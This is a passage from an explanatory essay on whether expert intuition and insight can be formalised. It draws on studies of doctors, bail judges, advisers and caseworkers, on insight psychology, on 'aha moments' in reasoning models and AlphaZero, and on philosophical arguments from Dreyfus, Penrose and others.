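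|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 55% | 4 | 440 |
| Score, admitting above 1 | 60% | 8 | 390 |
| Score, admitting above 7 | 79% | 113 | 93 |

Following the most accurate rule would send home 113 people who need a hospital. No emergency department would accept that, and the doctors were clearly trying to avoid it. The cut-off of 1, which guidelines support, is a fairer comparison. It would prevent about 50 unnecessary admissions but lead to roughly 4 more dangerous discharges.

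The 42 harmful swaps show that the doctors knew something extra, but not that they knew a lot. A swap would have made no difference in 956 of the 1,000 pairs, partly because the doctors admitted 86 per cent of all patients and so seldom treated two matched patients differently.

The test also doesn't show that the doctors used intuition. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but the score doesn't include them, and the patient's electronic record may not mention them. A doctor who asks about them gains an advantage that the test can't distinguish from a colleague's unexplained sense that a patient is gravely ill. The test could also pick up information that has nothing to do with the individual patient. If one hospital had sicker patients and more cautious doctors, that difference between hospitals would be enough to link decisions to outcomes.

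Researchers could narrow down the explanations by recording a suspected fact and running the test again. If the doctors' advantage disappeared once the pairs also matched on blood thinners, the drug would probably explain it. If the advantage remained, it might come from intuition or from another unrecorded fact. Each added item also makes identical pairs harder to find, and Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test works poorly with many items, so in practice matching could not rule out every explanation except intuition.

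### When the decision changes the outcome

The test treats a decision as a prediction, but experts usually make decisions to change what happens. *Discretion in the Loop* adapts the test to such decisions, using records from Georgia State University, where specially trained advisers supported 520 students in a randomised trial. After six years, their graduation rate was 7 per cent higher than that of students with ordinary advisers. The trial showed that the programme worked, but not whether the advisers' own judgement contributed.

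The study calls an action expertly targeted if it meets three conditions. It must improve the student's prospects, the adviser must have chosen it because of a fact that was not available to the algorithm, and it must help this student more than it would help a student for whom that fact was different. In one case, a student had a medical condition that made it hard to walk far. The adviser planned a timetable with classrooms close together, and the student earned high grades that term. The same timetable would have done little for a student who could walk easily.

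Schechtman and her co-authors prove that data on students' recorded characteristics, advisers' actions and outcomes alone can never establish that an action was expertly targeted. They construct two causal stories that produce the same data, with expert targeting in only one of them. Suppose, for example, that half the students receive a degree plan, and that 70 per cent of those with a plan get high grades, compared with 50 per cent of those without.

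- In one world, the adviser gives plans to the students she has found to be confused about their course requirements. A plan raises their chance of high grades from 40 to 70 per cent. The other students would have a 50 per cent chance with or without one.
- In the other world, plans do nothing. Well-organised students ask for them, and these students have a 70 per cent chance of high grades anyway.

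The adviser is an expert in the first world and has no effect in the second, but the records are identical in both. Records of more students would not help, because they still would not show what would have happened otherwise.

The test can still identify actions that might be expertly targeted. An expertly targeted action will normally be linked to outcomes among students with similar records, unless two effects cancel exactly. Five of the 20 recorded types of action passed the test. Recommending a timetable was linked to staying enrolled, and drawing up a degree plan was linked to high grades. The other three, including correcting a student's timetable, were linked to lower grades. Advisers were probably helping students who were already in trouble, although they may instead have been harming these students.

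The researchers estimate from this that two-thirds of the advisers' actions were plausibly targeted using expertise. That figure is generous because it counts every instance of the five types. They also matched students only on what the university knew at enrolment, so an adviser could have produced a link just by looking up last term's grades.

The best evidence of expertise therefore comes from the advisers' notes, which describe students' money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances. Even these notes are incomplete, because the advisers chose what to mention and left 1,888 comments across 5,269 meetings, about one for every three.

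### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

When an official overrules an algorithm, the official may know something the algorithm doesn't, or may be making a mistake. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured which was more common among 62 bail judges in a large American city. The judges decide whether defendants go free before trial, and by law they must consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime. An algorithm calculates this risk and recommends release or detention. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the judges detained 12 per cent of the defendants the algorithm recommended for release and released 54 per cent of those it recommended for detention.

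A simple count of misconduct would be unfair to lenient judges, who take more risks by releasing more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge freed 80 per cent of defendants, they compared that judge with a rule that freed the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. Some of the people the algorithm would have freed were in jail, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved if released. The researchers estimated this using the most lenient judges, who released almost everyone. Because cases were assigned to judges almost at random, these judges' results indicated how the people detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

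About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. An estimated 69 per cent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, with a margin of error from roughly 40 to 97 per cent. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 extra offences a year.

The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm. Luck probably doesn't explain this, because judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second. These judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others and had no more experience. The only clear difference was that fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

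The researchers also built models of the judges, as Goldberg had done with clinicians, but used a more flexible method than a weighted sum. The models of skilled and unskilled judges performed almost identically, since both groups used the recorded facts in much the same way. The skilled judges did better than their own models, while the unskilled judges did worse than theirs. The models had therefore left out valuable knowledge in the skilled group and mostly error in the unskilled group.

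Some of the error had identifiable causes. The unskilled judges were harsher towards defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk. Their release rate also fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after a hearing for an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The skilled judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, unskilled judges put much more weight on demographic factors such as race, while skilled judges put more on mental health, drug use and money. The skilled judges could therefore name at least some of the information they used, and courts could record it or teach other judges to ask about it.

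An override may also reflect a judge's incentives. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before they faced re-election, then went back to normal. Misconduct hardly changed, so the judges had probably not become better at spotting danger. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compared bail decisions made with and without an explicit recommendation. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may expect more blame if a release against the algorithm's advice goes wrong.

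### Child-welfare screeners

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child abuse and neglect hotline where workers used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had caused the tool to display some wrong scores. The workers' decisions matched the correct scores better than the wrong ones displayed, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary. These overrides were useful, but they are not evidence that the workers knew something beyond the data, because the correct scores were themselves calculated from recorded facts. The workers may have reached a similar assessment from the same files.

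*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) finds that newer workers at a child-abuse hotline followed an algorithm's score more closely than senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. The senior workers were also far more likely to send a case for investigation, even when the score and other recorded characteristics were the same. They may have recognised dangers that the tool missed, or they may have had a lower threshold for investigating. If they did know more, the agency could lose that knowledge as they left, because their replacements would have learned the job with the score in front of them.

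In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed recordings of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams discussed 207 reports. Some teams had access to a risk score from 1 to 20 and some did not. The teams with scores paid attention to very high and very low ones and mostly ignored those in the middle. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision.

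The caseworkers objected to individual scores rather than to the tool on principle. They said that these scores relied too heavily on a family's history or on particular risk factors, and lacked context that the caseworkers had. Because they gave these reasons aloud, an agency could collect them and add the most common missing facts to the tool. It would be harder to find out whether the reasons were good, because the agency takes no further action on a report it screens out and may never learn what was happening in that home.

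## Insight and the feeling of having found the answer

An expert can also change her mind about what the problem is. Suppose the emergency doctor is at first reassured by the man's normal pulse, since heavy bleeding usually makes the heart race. Then she remembers that he takes a beta blocker, a heart drug that keeps the pulse slow. She can now infer very little from his pulse, so she checks whether his blood pressure drops when he stands up. She has had an insight, a sudden change in how someone sees a problem, which makes a solution appear.

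The doctor's worry about the man's appearance was an intuition, a judgment without reasons. Her insight was just as sudden but came with a reason, which a colleague can check, and a programmer could add beta blockers to the risk score. The result of an insight is therefore often easy to formalise, but the step that leads to it is harder, because she cannot say why she thought of the drug when she did.

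Intuition and insight overlap in some famous cases. *Understanding intuition* (Dörfler and Ackermann, 2012) divides intuition into intuitive judgement, which evaluates or chooses, and intuitive insight, which creates new knowledge. In both, the person cannot explain how the result arose. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss said that he had long had his solutions but did not yet know how he would arrive at them. The mathematician Henri Poincaré had an idea about a class of functions as he boarded a carriage on an excursion, and felt certain of it before he had time to check. Dörfler and Ackermann call an insight non-intuitive when solvers can explain how they reached the answer, as they can with many puzzles.

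They drew their distinction from a review of the literature and ran no experiments to test it. Stories like Poincaré's also survive because the idea turned out to be right. Mathematicians have less reason to write about ideas they felt certain of but later gave up.

### The socks problem

A drawer contains loose black and brown socks in a ratio of five to four. How many must you take out to be certain of a matching pair? Roitblat reports in *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence* that many educated people treat this as a sampling question. If there are five black socks and four brown ones, for example, the chance that the first two match is 32 in 72, or 44 per cent. A solver might then start working out how much each extra sock raises that chance.

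The calculation is correct, but it rests on the false assumption that the ratio matters. The solver drops this assumption when she notices that the problem requires a guaranteed match. She then finds the solution in a few seconds and can prove it to anyone. If the first two socks differ, she has one of each colour, and the third must match one of them. The answer is therefore three, whatever the ratio.

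### Restructuring, constraints and chunks

The Gestalt psychologists, a German school of the early twentieth century, called this change restructuring. One of them, Wolfgang Köhler, watched chimpanzees stack boxes to reach bananas. The same boxes now had a different role in the situation. Restructuring describes insight well but does not explain what causes it.

Representational change theory, which the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson proposed in the 1980s, goes further. It holds that people begin with a faulty picture of the problem and can escape from it in two ways. Günther Knoblich and colleagues studied both with false equations made of matchsticks, which people had to correct by moving one stick:

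- **Relaxing a constraint.** In III = III + III, most people look for a number to change. The solution is to turn the upright stick of the plus sign on its side, which gives III = III = III. The solver has to give up the assumption that an equation has only one equals sign.
- **Breaking up a chunk.** In XI = III + III, the solver has to stop seeing X as a single symbol. It consists of two crossed sticks, and moving one of them turns it into a V, which gives VI = III + III.

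According to Ohlsson's theory, these changes can happen without conscious thought. In a rival account, progress monitoring theory, solvers consciously judge whether each move brings them closer to the goal, and look for a different approach when it does not. If this account is right, solvers could report the search that leads to an insight.

There is some evidence that unconscious influences contribute to insight. In *Where Does Eureka Come From?*, participants received hints that they could not report. A correct hint multiplied by 1.87 the odds that they would describe a correct solution as an insight. If half of the correct solutions felt like insights without a hint, about 65 per cent would with one. An idea that seems to come from nowhere may therefore have an ordinary source that the solver did not notice.

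### Whether people feel an insight coming

In the 1980s the psychologist Janet Metcalfe asked people to rate how close they felt to a solution while they worked on a problem. They wrote down a number every 10 or 15 seconds, from 0 for cold to 10 for certain, as *How to Detect Insight Moments in Problem Solving Experiments* describes. The ratings rose gradually on puzzles with many steps, but on insight problems they tended to stay low until just before the answer. High ratings shortly before an answer to an insight problem predicted that the answer would be wrong, perhaps because people were talking themselves into something that only seemed good enough.

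These two groups of puzzles may have differed in other ways, such as difficulty. Later researchers therefore used one kind of puzzle and asked after each solution whether it had come with an "aha" experience. Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues (2018), in *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles*, gave 36 adults sets of three words and asked for a fourth that forms a compound with each. For *power*, *shoe* and *radish*, the answer is *horse*. Every few seconds, participants rated how close they felt to the answer, from 0 to 4. Over the last three ratings before a correct answer, their ratings rose 2.59 points when the solution came with an aha and 1.43 when it did not.

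The instructions may have produced part of that difference. They described an aha as sudden, so people who had just felt a jump had a reason to report an aha. But a similar definition had no such effect in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe, 2016). In that experiment, 51 students watched 15-second videos of 32 magic tricks and tried to work out how each was done. They rated how close they felt to a solution on a 100-point scale. These ratings rose by 2.9 points before insights and 0.3 before other solutions, a difference that chance could easily explain. The comparison included only 50 insights, because the researchers had to leave out tricks that students had solved too quickly to give enough ratings.

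The classic result is therefore less secure for the aha experience than for the type of problem. Participants in the word experiment also reported an aha for 57 per cent of the solutions that researchers showed them after they had failed to find the answer. The feeling seems to accompany sudden understanding, even when someone else supplies the solution.

### How often insights are right

People are more often right when a solution comes as an insight than when they work it out step by step. The first row of the table comes from the magic tricks, and the others come from *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, which tested more than 400 people on three kinds of word puzzle.

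| Puzzle | Correct with insight | Correct without insight |
|---|---|---|
| Magic tricks | 57% | 37% |
| Compound words | 63% | 38% |
| TriBond | 38% | 19% |
| LocBond | 63% | 34% |

One explanation, which *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* attributes to Salvi and colleagues, is that an insight arrives complete or not at all. Someone working step by step can stop halfway and guess, especially when time is short. The advantage of insight may therefore come as much from these wrong guesses as from the accuracy of insights themselves, and it might shrink if people had more time.

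Even so, 121 of the 281 insights about magic tricks were wrong. The students' average confidence in these wrong insights was 74 out of 100, the same as in correct solutions reached without insight. When they then chose from four possible explanations, they picked the one closest to their own answer after 63 per cent of wrong insights and after 51 per cent of other wrong answers.

Hedne and colleagues also measured metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. On their scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The students scored 0.64 for solutions without insight, which is clearly above chance. They scored 0.57 for solutions with insight, which could have been chance. But the experiment was too small to establish that the two scores really differed.

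The feeling can also make ideas unrelated to the solution seem true. In *The Dark Side of Eureka*, Laukkonen and colleagues (2020) had 300 people judge whether statements were true. Some statements contained a scrambled word, such as "ithlium" for "lithium" in a sentence about metals. People rated statements as truer after solving the anagram, even when the statements were false, and the effect was strongest when the solution came with an aha moment. But solving an anagram gives no evidence that the statement containing it is true. The doctor should likewise base her decision on the blood pressure reading, however strongly the thought of the beta blocker struck her.

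### What a formal model has to be given

To solve a problem by searching, a computer needs a starting state, a goal and a set of permitted moves. Roitblat calls problems that come with all three "path problems", and points out that insight problems do not. In a classic example that Norman Maier studied in 1931, two strings hang from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. The task is to tie them together, and the room contains a table, a wrench, a screwdriver and a lighter.

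A programmer might let the simulated person walk, pick things up, hold a string and tie a knot. The program could try every sequence of these moves and correctly return no solution. The solution is to tie the screwdriver to one string as a weight, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other string. If the programmer adds "swing a weighted string" to the list of moves, the program will find this solution quickly, but the programmer will have supplied the insight.

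One response is to make the program search for a better representation as well. In *In Search of Insight* (1990), Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon applied this idea to the problem of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. There are far too many arrangements for trial and error to be practical. A more useful representation includes the colours of the squares. Each domino covers one black and one white square, but the missing corners have the same colour, leaving 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. People solved the problem faster when the board drew attention to the two kinds of square. Kaplan and Simon's account reproduces both the long period without progress and the benefit of such hints, but it still needs a supply of features worth noticing, such as colour.

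Bayesian model reduction produces a sudden change by simplifying a model that already exists. Friston and colleagues (2017), in *Active Inference, Curiosity and Insight*, used it in a simulated agent that had to discover a hidden rule. The agent compares its full model with a simpler version that has fewer adjustable parts:

evidence ratio = P(data | simpler model) ÷ P(data | full model)

Suppose the full model allows a cue to be right any fraction of the time, with every fraction equally likely at the start, while in the simpler model the cue is always right. If the cue has been right n times in a row, the probability of that run is 1/(n + 1) under the full model and 1 under the simpler one. This favours the simpler model by a factor of n + 1, or 10 after nine successes. The agent can make this comparison from past experience, so it can arrive at the rule without new data, as a person might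 after a walk. But it can only remove possibilities from its model, so it could never conclude that a screwdriver can serve as a weight unless the model already allowed for that.

Sudden changes in behaviour can come from gradual learning. In *Abrupt and Spontaneous Strategy Switches Emerge in Simple Regularised Neural Networks*, Löwe and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge the direction of moving dots. Partway through, the dots' colour also began to predict the answer, but nobody told the participants. Some abruptly switched to using colour and others never did. Small neural networks that learned by tiny adjustments showed the same delay and abrupt switch, again only in some cases. Before switching, these networks had gradually learned about colour, but this learning did not yet affect their answers. However, the networks had received colour as an input from the start.

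In all three models, the programmer had supplied the materials for the winning representation. This supports the view that insight leaves the space it was given, but only if "given" means what the problem statement contains. The person who swings the string already knew that screwdrivers are heavy and that heavy things swing. No one has listed everything she could have used, or found the rule she used to pick these two facts, though such a rule may still exist, as with the doctor's intuition. Roitblat expected computers to lag behind for some time on problems that need creativity, but AI systems have since proved famous theorems.

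### "Aha moments" in reasoning models

Large language models learn from text, so nobody writes out a list of representations for them. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training one by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting but no examples of how to reason. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. During training, one version broke off in the middle of an equation, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started again. The company also reported that the model suddenly began using the word "wait" more often, and presented this as a sign that it had developed new ways of reasoning by itself.

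The word "wait" is a poor sign of that. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 models that had hardly ever written it before reinforcement learning. After that training, their accuracy on a set of mathematics problems had risen by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of them still hardly ever used the word. Models usually picked it up from training data. Of 14 models that had not used it before, 13 began to after training on examples of written reasoning. Reinforcement learning could then make the word more common in models that already used it. In one series of models, it rose from about 5 to nearly 13 occurrences per 1,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

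Changes of approach are a better test of insight than a single word. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had an AI judge look for them in more than a million pieces of written reasoning, mostly from small models, and it found one in about 6 per cent. The smallest model answered mathematics problems correctly 14 per cent of the time when it changed its approach and 33 per cent when it did not. The gap shrank to about 8 points when they compared attempts at the same problem. A model may change its approach mainly when an attempt is already going badly, so the gap does not prove that changing approach does harm.

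When the researchers ran the same problems again with an added instruction to reconsider, the model's accuracy rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers but changed 23,500 right ones to wrong. Some of the gain may have come from trying twice rather than from the instruction.

Newer models improve their answers more often than they make them worse. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 400 rebus puzzles, in which the arrangement of words or pictures stands for a phrase. Every model's final answers were more accurate on average than the first answers in its written reasoning, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. But depending on the model, they failed to adopt 8 to 60 per cent of the better interpretations they had found. When they identified something that did not fit, they made no effective revision in 33 to 67 per cent of cases.

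Guo and colleagues then tested whether earlier reasoning was hindering the models. They took 60 cases in which the model Qwen 3.7 Plus had detected a conflict while favouring a wrong answer. With its earlier reasoning in view, the model kept the wrong answer 57 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed that reasoning but left the puzzle and the evidence of a conflict, the figure fell to 25 per cent. Correct answers rose only from 10 to 18 per cent. Giving up a false assumption is therefore not enough, because the model still has to find a better one. Removing the earlier reasoning also led to more errors in cases where the model had been right.

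All of these studies judge a model by what it writes, which may have little to do with how it reaches its answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested this by slightly changing the numbers in a written step and measuring how much the model's confidence in its final answer moved. In the large model Kimi-K2.6, more than 30 per cent of the steps on mathematics problems had almost no effect on that confidence. Such steps can include passages where a model appears to check its own work.

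There is also evidence that reflection is useful. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) found that a model with aha moments was less likely to get stuck in repetition on hard problems. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted errors into models' reasoning and found that fewer of them affected the answer when the model had been trained to reason. But a reviewer should not trust an answer more because the model wrote "wait" before giving it. It would be better to check the answer, or to ask the model to reconsider and see whether the answer changes.

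### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

A machine can also find a new way of representing a problem, which people can then learn. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players might lack. They compared the activity in its neural network along a line of play it preferred with the activity along a worse one, and looked for patterns that distinguished the two. They kept only patterns that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples.

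Four grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated these concepts. Next they studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, then attempted new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. The study had few players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier positions.

Each concept already had a formal description, a list of numbers inside the network, but the numbers would have meant nothing to a chess player. So the researchers had to teach the concepts through examples, much as the universities Polanyi described taught students to identify diseases. They measured whether the grandmasters found the right moves, so their results don't show whether the players suddenly saw the positions differently or gradually learned another pattern to recognise.

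## Arguments that no mathematics could capture the human part

A doctor's judgement may follow a rule even when she cannot describe how she judges and researchers cannot find the rule. Four arguments are meant to show that some part of human thought is beyond every possible computation, so that no amount of data or effort would yield a formal description of it. If one of them succeeded for judgements like the doctor's, hospitals would always have a reason to involve her in the decision. Otherwise, they need her only as long as she knows or notices something that no program does.

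### Dreyfus and the rules for applying rules

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, when most AI researchers were trying to make computers intelligent by giving them facts and explicit rules. One of his main arguments against this approach has four steps:

1. To follow a rule, a person must recognise whether it applies to the case at hand.
2. If recognising this also means following a rule, the person must first recognise whether that further rule applies, and so on without end.
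3. People do manage to act, so at some point they respond to a situation without following a rule.
4. Computers can only follow rules, so they cannot do what people do at that point.

Suppose a hospital tells its doctors to admit any patient who looks grey. A doctor has to judge whether this man looks grey. The hospital could add that he must be greyer than usual, but then she has to judge his usual colour and allow for the lighting. However many instructions the hospital adds, she will still have to judge by looking at him.

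The first three steps are persuasive, but the fourth is doubtful. A computer doesn't need endless rules either, because its circuits carry out basic instructions without consulting a rule about how to do so. Dreyfus replied that a computer wrongly starts from isolated facts that mean the same in every situation, whereas a person starts from familiarity with the whole situation, which comes from having a body and growing up in a culture.

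This was a good criticism of the programs of the time, but neural networks learn from examples. A network trained on photographs of patients contains no rule about greyness. Its programmers wrote only the rules for multiplying numbers and for adjusting the network after each error, so any sensitivity to skin colour and lighting came from the photographs. The network responds to a new photograph without first selecting a rule to apply, much as Dreyfus thought people do.

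Dreyfus saw that his original argument did not apply to neural networks. In the 1992 edition of the book, he argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared enough of their bodies, needs and way of life. That is a prediction about where learned systems will fail, and researchers can test it task by task. It has not held for every kind of expert judgement, since language models without bodies have outdone specialists at predicting which AI experiments would work. It may hold better for tasks that depend on touch or on knowing what pain is like.

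### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

The British philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, in books from 1989 and 1994, based their arguments on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. Because the rules are mechanical, a computer can check any proof in such a system. A system is consistent if nobody can derive both a statement and its negation in it.

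Gödel coded statements and proofs as numbers, which allows a statement about numbers to be about proofs as well. For any system F that includes basic arithmetic, he could then construct a statement G with this meaning:

G: "G has no proof in F."

Suppose G had a proof in F. F can check proofs mechanically, so it would also contain a proof that G has a proof. F would then prove both G and its negation, making it inconsistent. So if F is consistent, G has no proof in F, which makes G true. Adding G to the axioms produces a larger system with a new statement of the same kind.

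Lucas and Penrose use this to argue against the idea that a mathematician's mind works like a program. Suppose some system F proves exactly the truths that a mathematician could ever establish. F cannot prove G, but the mathematician can see from the reasoning above that G is true. She has established something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning applies to every F, so no program could match her.

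The standard objection, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised in 1960, is that she knows only that *if* F is consistent, G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To drop the "if", she would have to know that F is consistent. But the argument assumes that F is a complete account of her mathematical reasoning, and she has no way of checking all of that for hidden contradictions. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years building arithmetic on axioms that he thought secure, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 that they led to a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a further problem for Lucas and Penrose, because it shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. A mathematician who was such a system would therefore be unable to prove that she was consistent, and as far as anyone can tell, real mathematicians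 cannot prove it of themselves either.

Lucas replied that anyone who offers F as a model of his mind must first vouch for its consistency. He pointed out that everything follows from a contradiction, and people don't believe everything. But people do hold contradictory beliefs without noticing and give one up when they notice, and a program could do the same. Penrose accepted that mathematicians make mistakes but held that the methods they regard as beyond doubt are sound. Those methods may well be sound, but his argument requires mathematicians to *know* that they are. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that the assumption that we know our own reasoning to be sound leads to a contradiction whether or not we are machines.

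The theorem also does not rule out a machine that does mathematics as well as people do. Füchslin and Flumini (2022) point out in *AI as Arational Intelligence?* that nobody expects a mathematician, human or artificial, to prove every truth.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would show little about the doctor, because Gödel's theorem matters only where the number of possible cases is unlimited. If each of the diagnostic program's nine items could have ten values, there would be a billion possible records. A table with a verdict for every record could reproduce any consistent way of judging them, including hers. Nobody could get her to fill in the table, but a computer could look up answers in it, so her verdicts on the records are computable. The same is true of verdicts on photographs, which contain a limited number of dots in a limited number of colours.

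### Landgrebe and Smith on irregular systems

Jobst Landgrebe, a mathematician and biochemist, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, start from the difficulty of modelling nature. They developed their argument in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and its main steps are:

1. A machine with human intelligence would have to emulate the human mind.
2. To emulate something on a computer, we need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
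3. Such models work only for systems that behave regularly, and the mind does not.
4. So no machine will have human intelligence.

The third step is the main subject of Landgrebe and Smith's essay *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*. They argue that we will only ever have predictive models of small portions of reality, because most systems, including the climate and the human brain, lack the regularities that such models need.

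Critics of formalisation are right that many systems are unpredictable in practice, but an unpredictable system can have a very short formal description. Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. Starting from 0.3, the sequence runs 0.84, 0.54, 0.99 and so on. A small error in the starting value doubles on average at each step, so an error of one in a million makes the forecast useless after about 20 steps. Yet the rule fits on one line, and a computer can produce as many such sequences as anyone wants.

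Landgrebe and Smith could reply that nobody has the corresponding rule for a brain, and that a brain changes as it learns and ages. This is a serious and perhaps permanent obstacle to predicting what a particular doctor will think on a given day.

It does not support the first step, however, because matching someone's performance does not require a model of her brain. The diagnostic program models patients. It needs a regular link between the recorded facts and serious bleeding, so it would work just as well if doctors' thoughts were completely chaotic. Chess programs likewise beat grandmasters without predicting their moves. The 2022 book also argued that machines would not master human language. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, which they learned to do from text, without a model of any speaker's brain.

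The argument is stronger when it is about the world in which the machine has to work. New drugs and diseases appear, and a program that has learned from old cases may go wrong on patients unlike any in its data. But irregularity also limits the doctor, since on Kahneman and Klein's account intuition needs stable cues as much as a formula does. She can still reason from general knowledge about a drug that came out last month, or ask the patient another question. Landgrebe and Smith recommend flexible heuristics of this sort in place of exhaustive models. No mathematical result settles whether machines are worse at using them, so that has to be tested by experiment.

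### Raikov and Pirani's "uncaused" decisions

In *Human-Machine Duality*, Alexander Raikov and Massimiliano Pirani (2022) argue that people can make decisions that are appropriate but "uncaused". Formal logic can represent only steps that follow from one another, so in their view no logical model can contain such decisions. They conclude that a system in which people and machines make decisions together needs a part that cannot be formalised, which people supply through their thoughts, feelings and unconscious impulses.

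A decision might be "uncaused" in the sense that the person knows of no cause for it. Many intuitions and insights are like that, but they can still have ordinary causes, such as the hints that participants in the insight experiments could not report. If a decision had no cause at all, it would be hard to explain why it was appropriate. If nothing about the man with the suspected bleed had influenced the doctor's worry, she would be right about patients like him no more often than by chance. The emergency doctors whom Alur and colleagues studied did better than chance on patients with identical records, so something outside those records must have influenced them.

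Raikov and Pirani could answer that such causes exist but logic cannot express them, and they look to quantum physics for support. Neurons consist of particles, and distant particles can be entangled, so measurements on them agree in ways that no classical theory allows. They suggest that particles in the brain communicate with distant ones, that this may underlie insight, and that a sudden solution resembles the collapse of a quantum state. In *Accelerating human–computer interaction through convergent conditions for LLM explanation*, Raikov, Giretti and colleagues apply similar ideas to large language models, which they believe cannot deal with the part of meaning that resists formalisation.

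The physics does not support this. Entanglement cannot carry a message, as Raikov and Pirani acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that delicate quantum states in the brain would last less than a trillionth of a second, while neurons take about a thousandth of a second or longer to act. Raikov and Pirani also cite a 2018 experiment as confirming that free will is unpredictable. In it, physicists used choices made by about 100,000 people to set their instruments for tests of quantum theory, but did not investigate what had caused those choices.

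Our thoughts would not be beyond mathematics even if quantum effects did shape them. Quantum theory is an exact mathematical theory, and an ordinary computer can calculate its predictions for a finite system to any desired accuracy, though perhaps extremely slowly. Penrose understood this, so he suggested that the mind depends on an undiscovered law of physics.

Their practical proposal is a way of running expert discussions so that a group reaches agreement sooner. Raikov and Pirani's *Contradiction of modern and social-humanitarian artificial intelligence* (2022) gives four rules, some of them in the language of topology, the branch of mathematics that studies shape and nearness. In everyday terms, they are roughly:

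- Arrange the goals in a tree and rank them by level and importance.
- Keep the possible meanings of the model distinct from one another.
- Sort the available resources into a limited number of classes.
- Have the participants contribute information that lies beyond logic and formal models.

The same paper proposes an "equation of hybrid reality", which in its simplest form is X = f(X), where X is the state of a person or machine and f is the act of questioning the world. The equation holds when further questions no longer change the state, as when a doctor stops ordering tests because another result would not alter her diagnosis. But many systems satisfy an equation this general, so it yields no predictions until someone specifies f. Specifying f for a human decision would mean describing what Raikov and Pirani consider impossible to formalise.

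Their main example of the discussion method is a tourism strategy for Moscow. The participants listed more than 65 factors, chose the 15 most important, and judged how strongly these affected one another. The organisers then built a model and compared it with large sets of data. Raikov and Pirani report that the process took 4 hours, against a baseline of 35 brainstorming sessions. This is a single case without a control group, and it doesn't show that the faster process produced a good plan. Fifteen factors can influence one another in 210 ways, so even if the group spent all 4 hours judging them, it had little more than a minute for each. Raikov and Pirani acknowledge that their claims still need substantiating and leave the experiments to future work. A fair test would randomly assign similar groups to structured or ordinary discussion and have judges rate the plans without knowing which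 method produced them.

The method might pass such a test, because the four rules do not depend on quantum physics. They also do not require the participants' contributions to be impossible to formalise. A joint decision can use a judgement that nobody has formalised. For example, the formula F = c(H, A) uses the doctor's verdict, H, without describing how she reached it, and would stay the same if someone later found a rule for H.

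### The proofs of autumn 2026

Penrose based his argument on mathematicians because he thought their insight was the clearest example of thinking that no program could do. In autumn 2026, AI systems found proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades.

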